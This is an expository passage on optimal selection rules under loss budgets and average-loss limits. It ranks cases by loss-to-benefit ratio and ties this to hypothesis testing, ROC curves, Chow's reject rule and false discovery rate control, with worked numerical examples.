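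For the converse, suppose that x has a lower ratio than x′ but s(x) ≥ s(x′). Consider the threshold rule that accepts everything with a score below s(x′) and half of the cases at s(x′), and set the budget equal to its expected loss. This rule accepts x′ half the time and x at most half the time. The decision-maker can accept x′ slightly less often, which frees a small amount of loss ε, and spend it on x. The total loss stays the same and the benefit changes by

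ε · r(x)/l(x) − ε · r(x′)/l(x′) > 0.

(If l(x) = 0, the decision-maker can accept more of x without adding expected loss.) No other threshold on s does better at this budget, because a lower one results in fewer accepted cases and a higher one exceeds the budget. The same argument applies to continuous features, with small groups of cases replacing x and x′.

A score that ranks the types B, A, C, D, E shows the difference between the two conditions. A threshold on this score is optimal at a budget of 0.054, where the ratio rule also accepts both A and B. At a budget of 0.010, the threshold accepts all the B cases and an eighth of the A cases, for a benefit of 0.06. The ratio rule uses the whole budget on A cases, for a benefit of 0.10.

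### Why the numbers themselves do not matter

Both conditions depend only on the order of the scores. Taking logarithms of the ratios, multiplying them by ten or replacing them with the ranks 1 to 5 leaves that order unchanged, so a threshold converted in the same way accepts the same cases. A score can therefore be a very poor estimate of l/r and still be optimal. *Know When to Abstain* likewise notes that any increasing transformation of a likelihood ratio gives an equally good test.

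Clémençon, Limnios and Vayatis (2023), in *A Bipartite Ranking Approach to the Two-Sample Problem*, use this fact to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. They use half of the data to learn a score that orders observations roughly as the likelihood ratio would. They then rank the other half by that score and apply a test that uses only the ranks, so they don't need to estimate the ratio itself.

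Someone who knows only the ranks cannot compute the shadow price, which is one divided by the threshold when the score is the ratio itself. A decision-maker therefore cannot use a threshold such as "rank 3" to compare budgets across departments.

The transformation also has to be the same for every case. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) decide which of a language model's answers to submit by measuring their "surprise", meaning how improbable their words were under the model. An answer's total surprise is its average surprise multiplied by its length. Because length varies between answers, a long correct derivation can get a worse total score than a short wrong answer, even when its average surprise is lower.

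### Simpler scores that give the same order

If every case has the same expected benefit r, dividing expected loss by r does not change the ranking of cases, so expected loss is a sufficient score. This applies when a decision-maker wants to accept as many cases as possible. For example, a hospital may want to use as many of a model's length-of-stay predictions as it can while limiting the total squared error. By Bai and Jin's result, it should then rank patients by the expected squared error of their predictions. If benefits differ, expected loss is still sufficient as long as dividing by r does not change the ranking.

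When the benefit is a correct answer and the loss is a wrong one, the probability of being correct is enough. Write η(x) for this probability. Then r = η, l = 1 − η and

l/r = (1 − η)/η = 1/η − 1,

which falls as η rises. The best rule releases the answers most likely to be correct, down to a cut-off of η = λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the shadow price. Chen and Li derive the same cut-off. Counting every released answer as a benefit of 1 would also rank answers by 1 − η, so a single rule maximises both the number of answers and the number of correct answers for a given budget of wrong ones.

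*Know When to Abstain* proves that a classifier's top probability is an optimal score if it equals the true chance of being correct. That assumption is stronger than necessary, because correct ranking is enough. A model that reports 99% when it is right 80% of the time, and 90% when it is right 60% of the time, is overconfident but still ranks its answers correctly. The ranking can fail when the overconfidence varies by subject. If the model reports 90% on both history and medicine but is right 85% of the time on history and 60% on medicine, it gives equal scores to cases with unequal ratios.

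The probability of being correct is also not enough when some mistakes are worse than others, as with the question-specific penalties that Lei and colleagues use. An answer with a 90% chance of being right and a penalty of 20 has a ratio of 2/0.9 = 2.2, while one with a 60% chance and a penalty of 2 has a ratio of 0.8/0.6 = 1.3. The model should therefore release the less certain answer first.

Sometimes expected benefit depends on expected loss, for instance when riskier projects also have higher expected benefits. Whether expected loss then works as a score depends on how expected benefit varies with it. In the table, k is any positive constant, and l lies strictly between 0 and 1.

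| Expected benefit r | Ratio l/r | Optimal order |
|---|---|---|
| k(1 − l) | l / (k(1 − l)) | Lowest expected loss first |
| k√l | √l / k | Lowest expected loss first |
| kl | 1/k | Any order |
| kl² | 1 / (kl) | Highest expected loss first |
| k(0.01 + l²) | Rises until l = 0.1, then falls | Both ends before the middle |

When benefit is proportional to loss, every rule that uses up the budget is equally good. When benefit grows with the square of the loss, accepting the safest cases first is the worst possible order. In the last row, the best rule for a small budget accepts very safe and very risky cases and rejects those in between, so no threshold on expected loss is optimal for every budget, whether it accepts the cases below it or those above it.

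The table relates the averages r(x) and l(x), and a formula that holds for individual cases need not hold for these averages. Suppose R = √L for each case. If a case's loss is always 0.1, its expected benefit is 0.32. If its loss is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, its expected loss is still 0.1, but its expected benefit is 0.1. The ratios of expected loss to expected benefit are 0.32 and 1, but a score based only on expected loss would rank the two cases equally.

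### The monotone likelihood ratio property

In hypothesis testing, the score is often a simple statistic, such as a sample mean or a count, and the benefit depends on which alternative is true. The statistician rarely knows which one is true, but under the monotone likelihood ratio property does not need to know in order to choose the optimal test.

Let Pθ be a family of distributions indexed by a number θ, with probabilities or densities pθ. The family has a monotone likelihood ratio in a statistic T if, for every pair θ < θ′, the ratio pθ′(x)/pθ(x) is a nondecreasing function of T(x). Larger values of T then favour larger values of θ. The ratio may be constant over a range of T, because T then only orders observations with equal likelihood ratios.

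The normal distribution with mean θ and a known standard deviation of 1 is an example. For a single measurement x, the likelihood ratio is

exp((θ′ − θ)x − (θ′² − θ²)/2),

which increases with x whenever θ′ > θ. As Hanel (2025) shows in *Weak-Star Compactness and the Neyman–Pearson Lemma*, the property also holds for any family of the form h(x) exp(η(θ)T(x) − κ(θ)) in which η is strictly increasing and T varies. This includes the number of defective items in a sample of fixed size, with θ as the defect rate.

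The Karlin–Rubin theorem applies to such families. Suppose the hypothesis is θ ≤ θ₀ and the alternative is θ > θ₀. Consider a test that rejects the hypothesis when T exceeds k, and rejects it with a fixed probability when T equals k. Choose k and that probability so that the test rejects with probability α at θ₀. This test is uniformly most powerful, which means that for every θ > θ₀, no test that rejects with probability at most α under every θ ≤ θ₀ has more power.

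Hanel's proof starts with a single alternative θ₁ > θ₀. The likelihood ratio of θ₁ to θ₀ never decreases as T increases, so a threshold on T has the form the Neyman–Pearson lemma requires and is the best test against θ₁. The threshold k and the acceptance probability depend only on the distribution of T at θ₀, so the same test is best against every θ₁. The test also stays within α at the other values of θ in the hypothesis, because its probability of rejection increases with θ and is therefore below α when θ is below θ₀. Any competing test must also keep its probability of rejection within α at θ₀, and the threshold test has at least as much power as every test that does.

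At a size of 5%, the cut-off of x = 1.645 from the previous section is therefore best for testing a mean of 0 against a mean of 3 as well as against a mean of 1. Against a mean of 3, the power is 91% and the likelihood ratio at the cut-off is 1.54, compared with 3.14 against a mean of 1. Setting the cut-off by a fixed likelihood ratio would require knowing the alternative mean, but setting it by the size does not. No single test is best against alternatives on both sides of θ₀, because the best test against a lower mean rejects the hypothesis for small x.

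A selection problem can have the same structure. For example, chemists who screen compounds may not have decided how active a compound must be to count as a success. *Ranking Data with Continuous Labels through Oriented Recursive Partitions* (2018) addresses this kind of problem and proves that one score can be optimal for every cut-off on the outcome only if a monotone likelihood ratio property holds. When it does, the expected outcome is such a score. The property fails if one family of compounds is reliably mediocre and another is usually inactive but occasionally excellent, because the mediocre family should rank first at a low cut-off but second at a high one.

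#### When the property fails

Suppose an instrument has normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when it works, and standard deviation 2 when it is faulty. The hypothesis is N(0, 1) and the alternative is N(0, 4), where the second number is the variance. The likelihood ratio of a reading x is

½ exp(3x²/8),

which depends on x only through its distance from zero. The best test at the 5% level rejects the hypothesis when |x| exceeds 1.96, and has a power of 32.7%. A threshold on x itself, at 1.645, has a power of 20.5%. It rejects the hypothesis at x = 1.7, where the likelihood ratio is 1.5, but not at x = −3, where it is 14.6. The reading contains all the information that the best test needs, and scoring by |x| instead of x recovers the lost power.

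*Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (Gneiting and Vogel, 2018) notes that two normal distributions have a monotone likelihood ratio only if their variances are equal. In most applications with normal data, a threshold on x is therefore not exactly optimal, but it loses little power if few cases lie where x ranks them in the wrong order. If the faulty instrument also reads 3 units too high on average, the likelihood ratio still rises again at very low readings, but hardly any readings are that low. The threshold at 1.645 then has a power of about 75%, within a tenth of a percentage point of the best test.

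A similar problem arises when people rank institutions or workers by noisy estimates of their performance. *Invidious Comparisons* (2020) considers how to select the units most likely to belong to a top group when the precision of each estimate is uncertain. Among units with the same estimated variance, one with higher estimated performance is not always more likely to belong to the top group, because an extremely good result may be more typical of a mediocre unit with erratic results than of a good unit with steady ones. A threshold on the estimate is therefore not always optimal.

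### Scores that discard information

Often the decision-maker sees only the score S = s(X), because someone else computed it or because the full record is too long to use. The problem is then the same as before with S as the only feature. By the law of total expectation, the expected benefit and loss of a case with score S are E[r(X) | S] and E[l(X) | S]. The best rule based on S therefore accepts cases in increasing order of

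E[l(X) | S] / E[r(X) | S].

A threshold on S is optimal among the rules based on S, at every budget, if and only if this ratio never decreases as S increases (again ignoring values of S with probability zero).

Suppose a score gives types B and C the same value. Together they have an expected benefit of 0.60 and an expected loss of 0.17, so their ratio of loss to benefit is 0.283. The best rule accepts all of A and 55.9% of the combined group. Its benefit is 0.294, compared with 0.30 when the decision-maker can tell B from C.

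The loss is small because B and C have similar ratios. Merging A with E is much more harmful. The combined group has a ratio of 0.446, which ranks it behind both B and C, so the decision-maker uses the whole budget on those two types and gets a benefit of 0.193. Merging A with B doesn't reduce the benefit at a budget of 0.054, because the rule accepts both types in full, but at a budget of 0.010 it lowers the benefit from 0.10 to 0.083.

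A score can put cases in the wrong order without discarding information. In the example, expected loss identifies the type of every case, so a rule based on it can still achieve 0.30 by accepting cases at 0.04 and 0.08, half of those at 0.30, and none at 0.05 or 0.50. A threshold on expected loss can't do this. If a score instead gives two types the same value, no rule based on that score can tell them apart.

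### The benefit–loss curve

A decision-maker who has a score and some estimate of benefits and losses can check the order by plotting cumulative expected benefit against cumulative expected loss as the threshold rises, starting with nobody accepted. At each score value, the slope of this curve is E[r | S] / E[l | S], the inverse of the ratio in the last section. The curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases, exactly when that ratio never decreases. So a threshold on S is optimal among rules based on S, at every budget, if and only if the curve is concave.

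Here is the curve for the score that ranks the five types by expected loss.

| Types accepted | Cumulative loss | Cumulative benefit | Slope of last segment | Best benefit for the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.008 | 0.04 | 5 | 0.08 |
| B, D | 0.018 | 0.06 | 2 | 0.17 |
| B, D, A | 0.034 | 0.22 | 10 | 0.233 |
| B, D, A, C | 0.094 | 0.42 | 3.33 | 0.42 |
| All | 0.194 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.52 |

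The slope jumps from 2 to 10 when the threshold reaches A, so A should have come before D. From a cumulative loss of 0.094 upwards, the curve coincides with the best one because both rankings put E last. With a budget that large, ranking by expected loss gives up no benefit.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve of a hypothesis test plots power against size, and its slope is the likelihood ratio. Concavity of the curve has long been known to be necessary for optimality. Medlock and Oppenheim (2020), in *Optimal ROC Curves from Score Variable Threshold Tests*, use this slope to prove that concavity is also sufficient when the curve comes from thresholds on a score. Gneiting and Vogel prove that a concave curve, a monotone likelihood ratio and an event probability that rises steadily with the score are equivalent, for both continuous and discrete scores. They also quote medical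 researchers who hold that direct use of a score with a non-concave curve "must be considered irrational". In credit scoring, *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* gives the same criterion for whether a bank can use a simple cut-off on its ratings.

The check does not require densities. *Estimation of a Likelihood Ratio Ordered Family of Distributions* (2020) expresses it through the probabilities of neighbouring intervals. For selection, this means dividing the scores into bands and requiring, for each pair of neighbouring bands, that

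(benefit of lower band) × (loss of higher band) ≥ (benefit of higher band) × (loss of lower band).

For D followed by A, the left side is 0.02 × 0.016 = 0.00032 and the right side is 0.16 × 0.010 = 0.0016, so the check fails.

The horizontal axis has to show loss. If it showed the number of cases accepted, a ranking by expected benefit would look perfect because the curve's slope would fall by construction, even though that ranking yields a benefit of only 0.18 at a budget of 0.054. For the same reason, *Precedence-Aware Resource Allocation* (2026) replaces the number of treatments with cumulative spending when treatments differ in cost.

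A concave curve means only that the decision-maker cannot improve on a threshold by using the same score differently. The score itself can still be poor. For example, a score that gives every case the same value produces a straight line, which counts as concave, but the only rule based on it is a lottery, with a benefit of 0.145 at a budget of 0.054. Judging the score requires comparing the height of its curve with that of other scores' curves. No curve can rise above that of the ratio rule. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* includes this result for ROC curves, where the best ordering is by the conditional probability of the event.

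#### Repairing a curve that is not concave

One repair is to pool neighbouring score values whose slopes are in the wrong order into a single group. In the table, D and A are out of order. Pooling them gives a slope of 6.9, steeper than B's slope of 5, so B has to join the group too. The resulting curve is the concave hull of the original, the lowest concave curve that lies on or above it. Choosing at random between two thresholds produces the same straight segments.

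Medlock and Oppenheim instead cut the curve into segments and reorder them by steepness, which recovers the best rule based on the score. At a budget of 0.018, the benefit is 0.06 with the original threshold, 0.116 with pooling and 0.17 with reordering. For the faulty instrument, reordering pairs each positive reading with the negative reading at the same distance from zero, which produces the two-sided test. Pooling gains nothing for this instrument at a size of 5%, because the curve coincides with its concave hull up to a size of about 12%.

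So reordering is always at least as good as pooling when the decision-maker knows the true curve. When the curve is estimated from data, pooling is often safer. Gneiting and Vogel observe that empirical ROC curves typically fail to be concave, and many of the bumps will be due to chance. Reordering on those bumps would move groups of cases to the front because a few of them happened to turn out well. Reordering makes sense when the bump is large compared with the sampling error, or when there is a reason to expect it, as with an instrument that can fail in both directions.

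### When the mix of cases changes

The mix of cases can change, as when a hospital sees more elderly patients in winter or a language model gets harder questions from a new group of users. If only the shares p(x) change, and r(x) and l(x) stay the same for each x, then every case keeps its ratio l/r and ranking by that ratio is still optimal. The threshold usually has to move, because it depends on the total loss of the cases ranked ahead of it.

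Chen and Li give an example in which the old threshold exceeds the budget after the cases become easier. A model's answers have probabilities of being correct that are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and at most 2% of all questions may receive a wrong answer. The best threshold is 0.8, since releasing the answers above it gives a wrong-answer rate of 0.2²/2 = 0.02. If the questions become easier, so that the probabilities are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the share of answers above 0.8 doubles from 20% to 40%, and the wrong-answer rate doubles to 4%. To bring the rate back to 2%, the threshold has to rise to 1 − √0.02, or about 0.859, and the shadow price increases from 4 to 6.07.

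The old threshold can also be too strict. Suppose that in the five-type example C shrinks from 20% to 5% of cases and D grows from 20% to 35%. The old rule, which accepts A, B and half of C, now has an expected loss of 0.0315 and leaves more than 40% of the budget unused. The new optimal rule accepts A, B, all of C and 86% of D. The threshold ratio rises from 0.30 to 0.50, and the benefit rises from 0.225 under the old rule to 0.28.

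When answers are either right or wrong, a strict enough cut-off can meet the loss budget for any mix of questions. If the model releases only answers with at least a 98% chance of being correct, at most 2% of the released answers will be wrong on average, and so at most 2% of all questions will receive a wrong answer. Chen and Li derive this bound and note that it often greatly reduces coverage. In their original population, a cut-off of 0.98 yields correct answers to 2% of questions, compared with 18% at 0.8.

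The ranking stays correct under a change in the mix only if the score separates cases with different ratios. Otherwise E[l | S] / E[r | S] is an average over types whose shares have changed. For example, when the score merged A with E, the group had a combined ratio of 0.446 and ranked after B and C. If A grows to 35% of cases and E shrinks to 5%, the combined ratio drops to 0.174 and the group should come first, ahead of B at 0.20. Moving the threshold cannot correct this, because the old ranking still puts the group third.

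## Limiting the average loss of accepted cases

A loss budget limits total loss, so it lets a decision-maker accept very risky cases as long as there are few of them. Many promises are instead about the accepted cases themselves. A company may promise that at most 10% of the answers its model releases are wrong, or a laboratory that at most 5% of its reported findings are false. Such promises limit the expected loss per accepted case:

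E[l(X)ψ(X)] / E[ψ(X)] ≤ β.

Take β = 0.10 for the five types. The best rule under the loss budget of 0.054 accepts A, B and half of C. Its average loss is 0.054 / 0.5 = 0.108, slightly over the limit. One way to meet the limit is to keep ranking by l/r and accept fewer C cases until the average falls to 0.10. This rule accepts A, B and 40% of C, for a benefit of 0.28. Another rule meets the same limit with a benefit of 0.35, and it accepts more C cases.

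### Deriving the rule

Multiplying the constraint by the share of cases accepted and moving everything to one side gives

E[(l(X) − β) ψ(X)] ≤ 0.

A rule that accepts nobody satisfies this version of the constraint, although its average loss is undefined. Each accepted case now contributes its *excess loss*, l(x) − β. A case below the limit has a negative excess and so creates slack for accepting cases above the limit.

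| Type | Benefit r | Excess loss l − β | Slack from accepting the whole type | (l − β)/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | −0.02 | +0.004 | −0.025 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.06 | +0.012 | −0.30 |
| D | 0.1 | −0.05 | +0.010 | −0.50 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.20 | −0.040 | 0.20 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.40 | −0.080 | 0.80 |

Accepting a case with l at most β adds benefit and never uses slack, so the best rule accepts all of A, B and D. Together they create 0.026 of slack. Choosing among the remaining cases is a loss-budget problem with 0.026 as the budget and l − β as the loss. By the earlier theorem, the decision-maker should accept these cases in increasing order of (l − β)/r. Type C comes first, and the slack is enough to accept 0.026 / 0.040 = 65% of it. The total benefit is 0.22 + 0.13 = 0.35. The rule accepts 73% of all cases with a total loss of 0.073, an average of exactly 0.10 per accepted case.

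Ranking by l/r fails here because it puts D behind C. The slack runs out partway through C, so the rule never accepts D, which would add 0.010 of slack, enough to accept another quarter of the C cases.

Basu, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Weighted False Discovery Rate Control in Large-Scale Multiple Testing*, derive the rule this way for hypothesis tests. They picture a knapsack whose capacity grows whenever the packer adds a safe item. They also note that the order among the safe items does not matter, because all of them go in. The ratio (l − β)/r puts D ahead of A, but the safe cases could be in any order as long as they come before the rest. The inverse ratio, benefit per unit of excess loss, is negative for the safe cases, so ranking by it from highest to lowest would wrongly put them last.

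To check that no other rule does better, let c be the value of (l − β)/r at which the slack runs out, and let μ = 1/c. The rule ψ* accepts a case when r − μ(l − β) is positive and rejects it when this is negative. The argument for losses of mixed sign then gives, for any other rule ψ,

E[rψ*] − E[rψ] ≥ μ (E[(l − β)ψ*] − E[(l − β)ψ]).

The first expectation in the bracket is zero because ψ* meets the limit with equality, and the second is zero or negative because ψ stays within the limit. So ψ* has at least as much benefit as ψ. Bai and Jin prove that (l − β)/r is also the best score for their own selection procedure when there are many cases.

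In the example μ is 5, and the test for acceptance becomes

r + 0.5 > 5l.

The rule therefore subtracts 5 units of benefit for each unit of loss and adds 0.5 for every accepted case, regardless of its benefit. For type D, it subtracts 0.25 from a benefit of 0.1, so it accepts this type only because of the added 0.5.

Any positive budget allows some acceptances, but if the average-loss limit β is below 0.04, the decision-maker must reject everybody, because every type's expected loss exceeds the limit. If β is at least 0.194, the average loss in the whole population, the decision-maker can accept everybody.

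### Which scores still work

If all cases have the same benefit, ordering them by (l − β)/r is the same as ordering by l. Expected loss is then the right score for every β, as it was for every loss budget, and only the threshold differs. The same is true when the benefit is a correct answer and the loss is a wrong one, because then r = 1 − l, and (l − β)/(1 − l) rises with l for any β below 1.

When benefits differ, ranking by expected loss can still give the right answer, as it does for the five types at β = 0.10, where C comes before E on either ranking. It would fail with a sixth type that had r = 0.1 and l = 0.20. This type would rank ahead of C by expected loss, but it would use 1.0 of slack per unit of benefit, five times as much as C. Bai and Jin expect the choice of score to matter most when excess loss and benefit are strongly positively correlated.

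An average-loss limit also changes the earlier table of formulas linking benefit to loss. When benefit is proportional to loss, every order is equally good under a budget, but under an average-loss limit the decision-maker should accept the cases with the lowest losses first. When benefit grows with the square of the loss, (l − β)/r rises until l = 2β and then falls, so apart from the safe cases, the worst cases to accept have about twice the permitted average loss.

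There may be no single ranking that is optimal at every limit β. Suppose the limit is 0.045. Only B adds slack. Per unit of benefit, A uses 0.035 / 0.8 = 0.044 of that slack and D uses 0.005 / 0.1 = 0.05, so the decision-maker accepts all of B and 14% of A. At a limit of 0.046, D uses only 0.04 per unit of benefit and moves ahead of A. The decision-maker now accepts all of B and D but only 6% of A. Loosening the limit therefore leads the decision-maker to reject some A cases accepted under the stricter limit. Increasing a loss budget never has this effect when benefits are positive.

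The ranking also depends on the denominator of the limit. If the limit applies to E[lψ] / E[wψ], where w(x) is a weight, the excess loss is l − βw and the index is (l − βw)/r. Setting w = 1 limits the average loss per accepted case. Setting w = r limits the loss per unit of benefit, and the index becomes l/r − β, which ranks cases the same way as l/r. A hospital that limits bed-days per life saved can therefore keep the ranking it would use for a fixed number of beds, but one that limits bed-days per admitted patient may need a different ranking.

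### Chow's rule and three ways to reject

Engineers met the constant-benefit version of this problem when they built machines to recognise characters and other patterns. Such a machine can reject an unclear pattern and pass it to a person. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derives the best rule for doing this. An error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of ε. Accepting the machine's answer on pattern x has an expected loss of l(x), the probability that the answer is wrong. The machine should therefore answer when l(x) < ε, or equivalently when the probability of its most likely class exceeds 1 − ε.

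Chow also found a relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. Raising the cut-off slightly above t admits patterns whose probability of error is about t, so reducing the rejection rate by one percentage point there adds about t percentage points of errors. Anyone who knows how the rejection rate varies with the cut-off can add up these increments to get the error rate, without checking any answers. Suppose the probabilities of error are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. A cut-off of 0.2 then accepts 40% of patterns, and 4% of all patterns get a wrong answer, which is 10% of those accepted.

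This calculation relies on accurate probabilities. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain estimation errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class, which improved the classification of remote-sensing images. Separate thresholds can help when overconfidence varies between classes, as it did between history and medicine in the earlier example.

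Chow's rule also requires a cost of rejection, which is hard to set when errors and rejections have consequences in different units. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare it with two models that do not require one. The bounded-improvement model, which Tadeusz Pietraszek introduced in 2005, limits the average loss on accepted cases and maximises the share accepted. Their own bounded-coverage model sets a minimum share to accept and minimises the average loss on accepted cases.

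If all five types have the same benefit, all three models can lead to the rule that accepts A, B, D and 65% of C.

| Model | What the user sets | What the rule optimises | Setting that gives this rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject cost | Cost of rejecting a case | Expected cost of errors and rejections | 0.30 |
| Bounded improvement | Highest average loss of accepted cases | Share accepted | 0.10 |
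| Bounded coverage | Lowest share accepted | Average loss of accepted cases | 73% |

(At a reject cost of exactly 0.30, accepting any other share of C is equally good.)

Franc and colleagues prove that the models always have a solution of the same form. The classifier should give the answer with the lowest expected loss for each x, since a better answer to an accepted case can only help. The selection rule should accept cases whose expected loss is below a threshold, reject those above it and, if necessary, choose at random for those at the threshold. A selection rule of this form is also optimal for a classifier that gives worse answers, as long as l(x) is the expected loss of the answers it gives. Under the bounded-improvement model, the threshold is never lower than the average-loss limit. In the example it is 0.30, three times the limit.

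They call s a *proper uncertainty score* if l(x) < l(x′) always implies s(x) < s(x′). This is the previous section's order-preserving condition with constant benefits, so the user can switch models by changing only the threshold.

### False discoveries

Large-scale hypothesis testing uses the same kind of limit. A geneticist may test thousands of genes for a link with a disease and follow up the ones that look promising. Here a case is a hypothesis that a gene has no link, and accepting the case means announcing a discovery. If the hypothesis is in fact true, the discovery is false and the loss is 1. The expected loss l(x) is the probability that the hypothesis is true given the data, which statisticians call the *local false discovery rate*. Suppose a share π₀ of hypotheses are true, and let f₀(x) be the density of the data under a true hypothesis and f(x) its density over all hypotheses.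 By Bayes' rule,

l(x) = π₀ f₀(x) / f(x).

The benefit is a true discovery, so r = 1 − l and the best ranking is by l. *Optimal control of false discovery criteria in the two-group model* (Heller and Rosset, 2019) credits this result to Wenguang Sun and Tony Cai, who proved in 2007 that a fixed threshold on the local false discovery rate yields the most true discoveries for a given average loss.

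Some discoveries matter more than others. Basu and colleagues let a false discovery of hypothesis i count aᵢ and a true one count bᵢ. In a search for regions of activity in a brain scan, for instance, aᵢ might be the size of the region, so that a large false region counts as a larger error. The limit α applies to the weighted share of false discoveries, with aᵢ in both the numerator and the denominator. The excess loss is then aᵢ(lᵢ − α), the expected benefit is bᵢ(1 − lᵢ), and the index is

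aᵢ(lᵢ − α) / (bᵢ(1 − lᵢ)).

If the two sets of weights are proportional, this again ranks hypotheses by lᵢ. Otherwise the order can depend on α. Suppose two hypotheses both have a = 1, but one has l = 0.20 and b = 1 and the other has l = 0.40 and b = 3. At α = 10%, their indices are 0.125 and 0.167, so the safer hypothesis comes first. At α = 1%, the indices are 0.238 and 0.217, and the order reverses. A budget on the expected number of false discoveries would use the ratios 0.25 and 0.22, and so would also put the riskier but more valuable hypothesis first.

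The dependence on α also lets researchers steer results by trying several limits and sets of weights. Basu and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the weights before seeing the data, justifying them in the analysis plan and avoiding extreme values. In a study of genetic variants and body mass index, they took weights from an earlier generation of participants to favour associations that were stable across generations.

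Yu, Wei and Jing (2026), in *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses*, select predictions from a classifier while limiting the share of incorrect ones, when some of the labels used to check the predictions are wrong. They prove that, in the limit of many cases, no score recovers more correct predictions than 1 − P(prediction correct | x), which is l(x) computed with the true labels. The result also holds when each group of predicted classes has its own error limit and threshold.

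Wrong labels do not necessarily change this ranking. Suppose a share ε of the labels are replaced by random draws from K classes. The chance that a prediction disagrees with its recorded label is then (1 − ε)l(x) + ε(1 − 1/K), which still rises with l(x). But the recorded error rate is misleading. With ten classes and 10% of labels replaced, predictions that are wrong 5% of the time disagree with their labels 13.5% of the time, so a user who ignored the noise would set the threshold far too strictly.

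### A ratio of expectations or an expected ratio

So far the limit has applied to a ratio of expectations, the expected loss divided by the expected number of acceptances. People who work in batches often limit the expected ratio instead, dividing loss by acceptances within each batch, counting a batch with no acceptances as zero, and averaging over batches. The *false discovery rate*, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced in 1995, is an expected ratio. The *marginal* false discovery rate is the corresponding ratio of expectations. Bai and Jin also state their guarantee as an expected ratio.

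The expected ratio of loss to accepted cases in a batch can differ considerably from the ratio of the totals across all batches. Suppose half of all batches each have 10 accepted cases and no loss, while the other half each have 90 accepted cases and a loss of 18. The ratio is 0% in half of the batches and 20% in the rest, so the expected ratio is 10%. But the total loss divided by the total number of accepted cases is 18%.

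A decision-maker can exploit this gap by concentrating losses in batches with many acceptances. Heller and Rosset prove that, for independent tests, a limit on the expected ratio allows at least as many true discoveries as the same limit on the ratio of expectations. The best rule still ranks hypotheses by their local false discovery rate, but its threshold depends on all the data in the batch. In their simulations, the gain was sometimes noticeable even with thousands of hypotheses.

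For a fixed threshold, the gap vanishes in very large batches because chance differences average out, but *Large-scale Multiple Testing* (Nie and Wu, 2023) proves that the best rules can still differ. With the five types, accepting A, B and D in a large batch gives an average loss of 0.057, and adding all of C raises it to 0.1175. Suppose the decision-maker adds all of C in 71.2% of batches and none of it in the others. The expected ratio is then 0.10, the average loss over all batches together is 0.103, and the benefit is 0.362 instead of 0.35. This works because the first C cases raise a batch's average loss more than later ones, which join a larger accepted group.

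Nie and Wu find more extreme examples with normally distributed measurements. However strong the real effects are, if the limit is strict enough, choosing at random between announcing every hypothesis as a discovery and announcing none misses fewer real effects on average than the best fixed threshold. Banning random choices does not remove the problem, because a rule can use one of the observations as its source of randomness.

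The extra benefit is a poor reason to adopt such a rule, because 71% of batches in the example exceed the limit, and a low average over many batches does not help someone who runs only one. Nie and Wu show that if the realised proportion must stay within the limit with high probability, the best achievable performance in large batches again matches that of the fixed threshold for the ratio of expectations.

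### Do safe cases subsidise risky ones?

Under the optimal rule, every accepted C case has three times the permitted average loss. The decision-maker can accept these cases only because A, B and D lower the average. Bai and Jin recommend an average-loss limit when only low-risk cases should be accepted, but the limit does not guarantee that every accepted case is low-risk.

Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022), in *The edge of discovery*, object that the false discovery rate is an average over the whole list, so it can be low even when the weakest discoveries are often false. They repeated simulations from Benjamini and Hochberg's original paper, using its procedure to hold the rate at 5%. In some settings, the discovery with the weakest evidence was false more than 30% of the time. A researcher could leave that discovery out, so following it up makes sense only if the benefit of two true discoveries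 makes up for the harm of one false one, regardless of the average for the rest of the list.

As the easy cases become easier, a limit on the average loss leaves more room to accept riskier ones. Suppose 75% of the null hypotheses are true, and each test gives a measurement with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 when the null hypothesis is true and on a higher value when there is a real effect. The table compares a 10% limit on the average probability that a discovery is false with a 10% cap on that probability for each discovery.

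| Centre for real effects | Limit | Real effects found | False discoveries on average | Chance that a discovery at the cut-off is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Average of 10% | 45% | 10% | 24% |
| 2 | Cap of 10% | 26% | 4.5% | 10% |
| 3 | Average of 10% | 88% | 10% | 51% |
| 3 | Cap of 10% | 66% | 2.1% | 10% |

When the effects are stronger, so many discoveries are nearly certain that the researcher can also accept findings that are more likely to be false than true and still keep the average loss within the limit.

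Under a limit on average loss, but not under a loss budget, a decision-maker can even create slack by accepting cases of no value. Suppose the decision-maker with the five types can also accept cases that have no benefit and no loss. Accepting enough of them to equal 10% of the original population creates 0.010 of slack. That allows another quarter of the C cases to be accepted, which raises the total loss from 0.073 to 0.088 while the reported average stays at 0.10. A company could do the same by having its model answer many trivial questions.

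Additional A cases also compete with C cases for a loss budget, so fewer C cases are accepted. They have the opposite effect under an average-loss limit, because they lower the average and make room for more C cases. A patient's access to a risky treatment can then depend on how many low-risk patients happened to arrive that month, which may be hard to justify to that patient.

The average is still the right quantity to limit when the people who rely on the accepted cases cannot tell them apart. If a user sees only that a model has released an answer, the chance that the answer is wrong is the error rate among all released answers. How the risk varies among those answers makes no difference to this user, but it matters to someone who can see the score or decide separately whether to act on each case.

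The alternative is to cap the expected loss of each case, accepting it only if l(x) is at most some value κ, regardless of the other cases. With κ = 0.10, the decision-maker accepts A, B and D for a benefit of 0.22, which is 37% less than under the average-loss limit, and leaves all the slack unused. The cap is also harder to verify. Counting losses among accepted cases gives an estimate of their average, but checking the cap requires accurate values of l(x) near the threshold, where there may be few cases. Soloff and colleagues give a procedure that controls the chance that the last discovery is false, provided that stronger evidence always makes a false discovery less likely.

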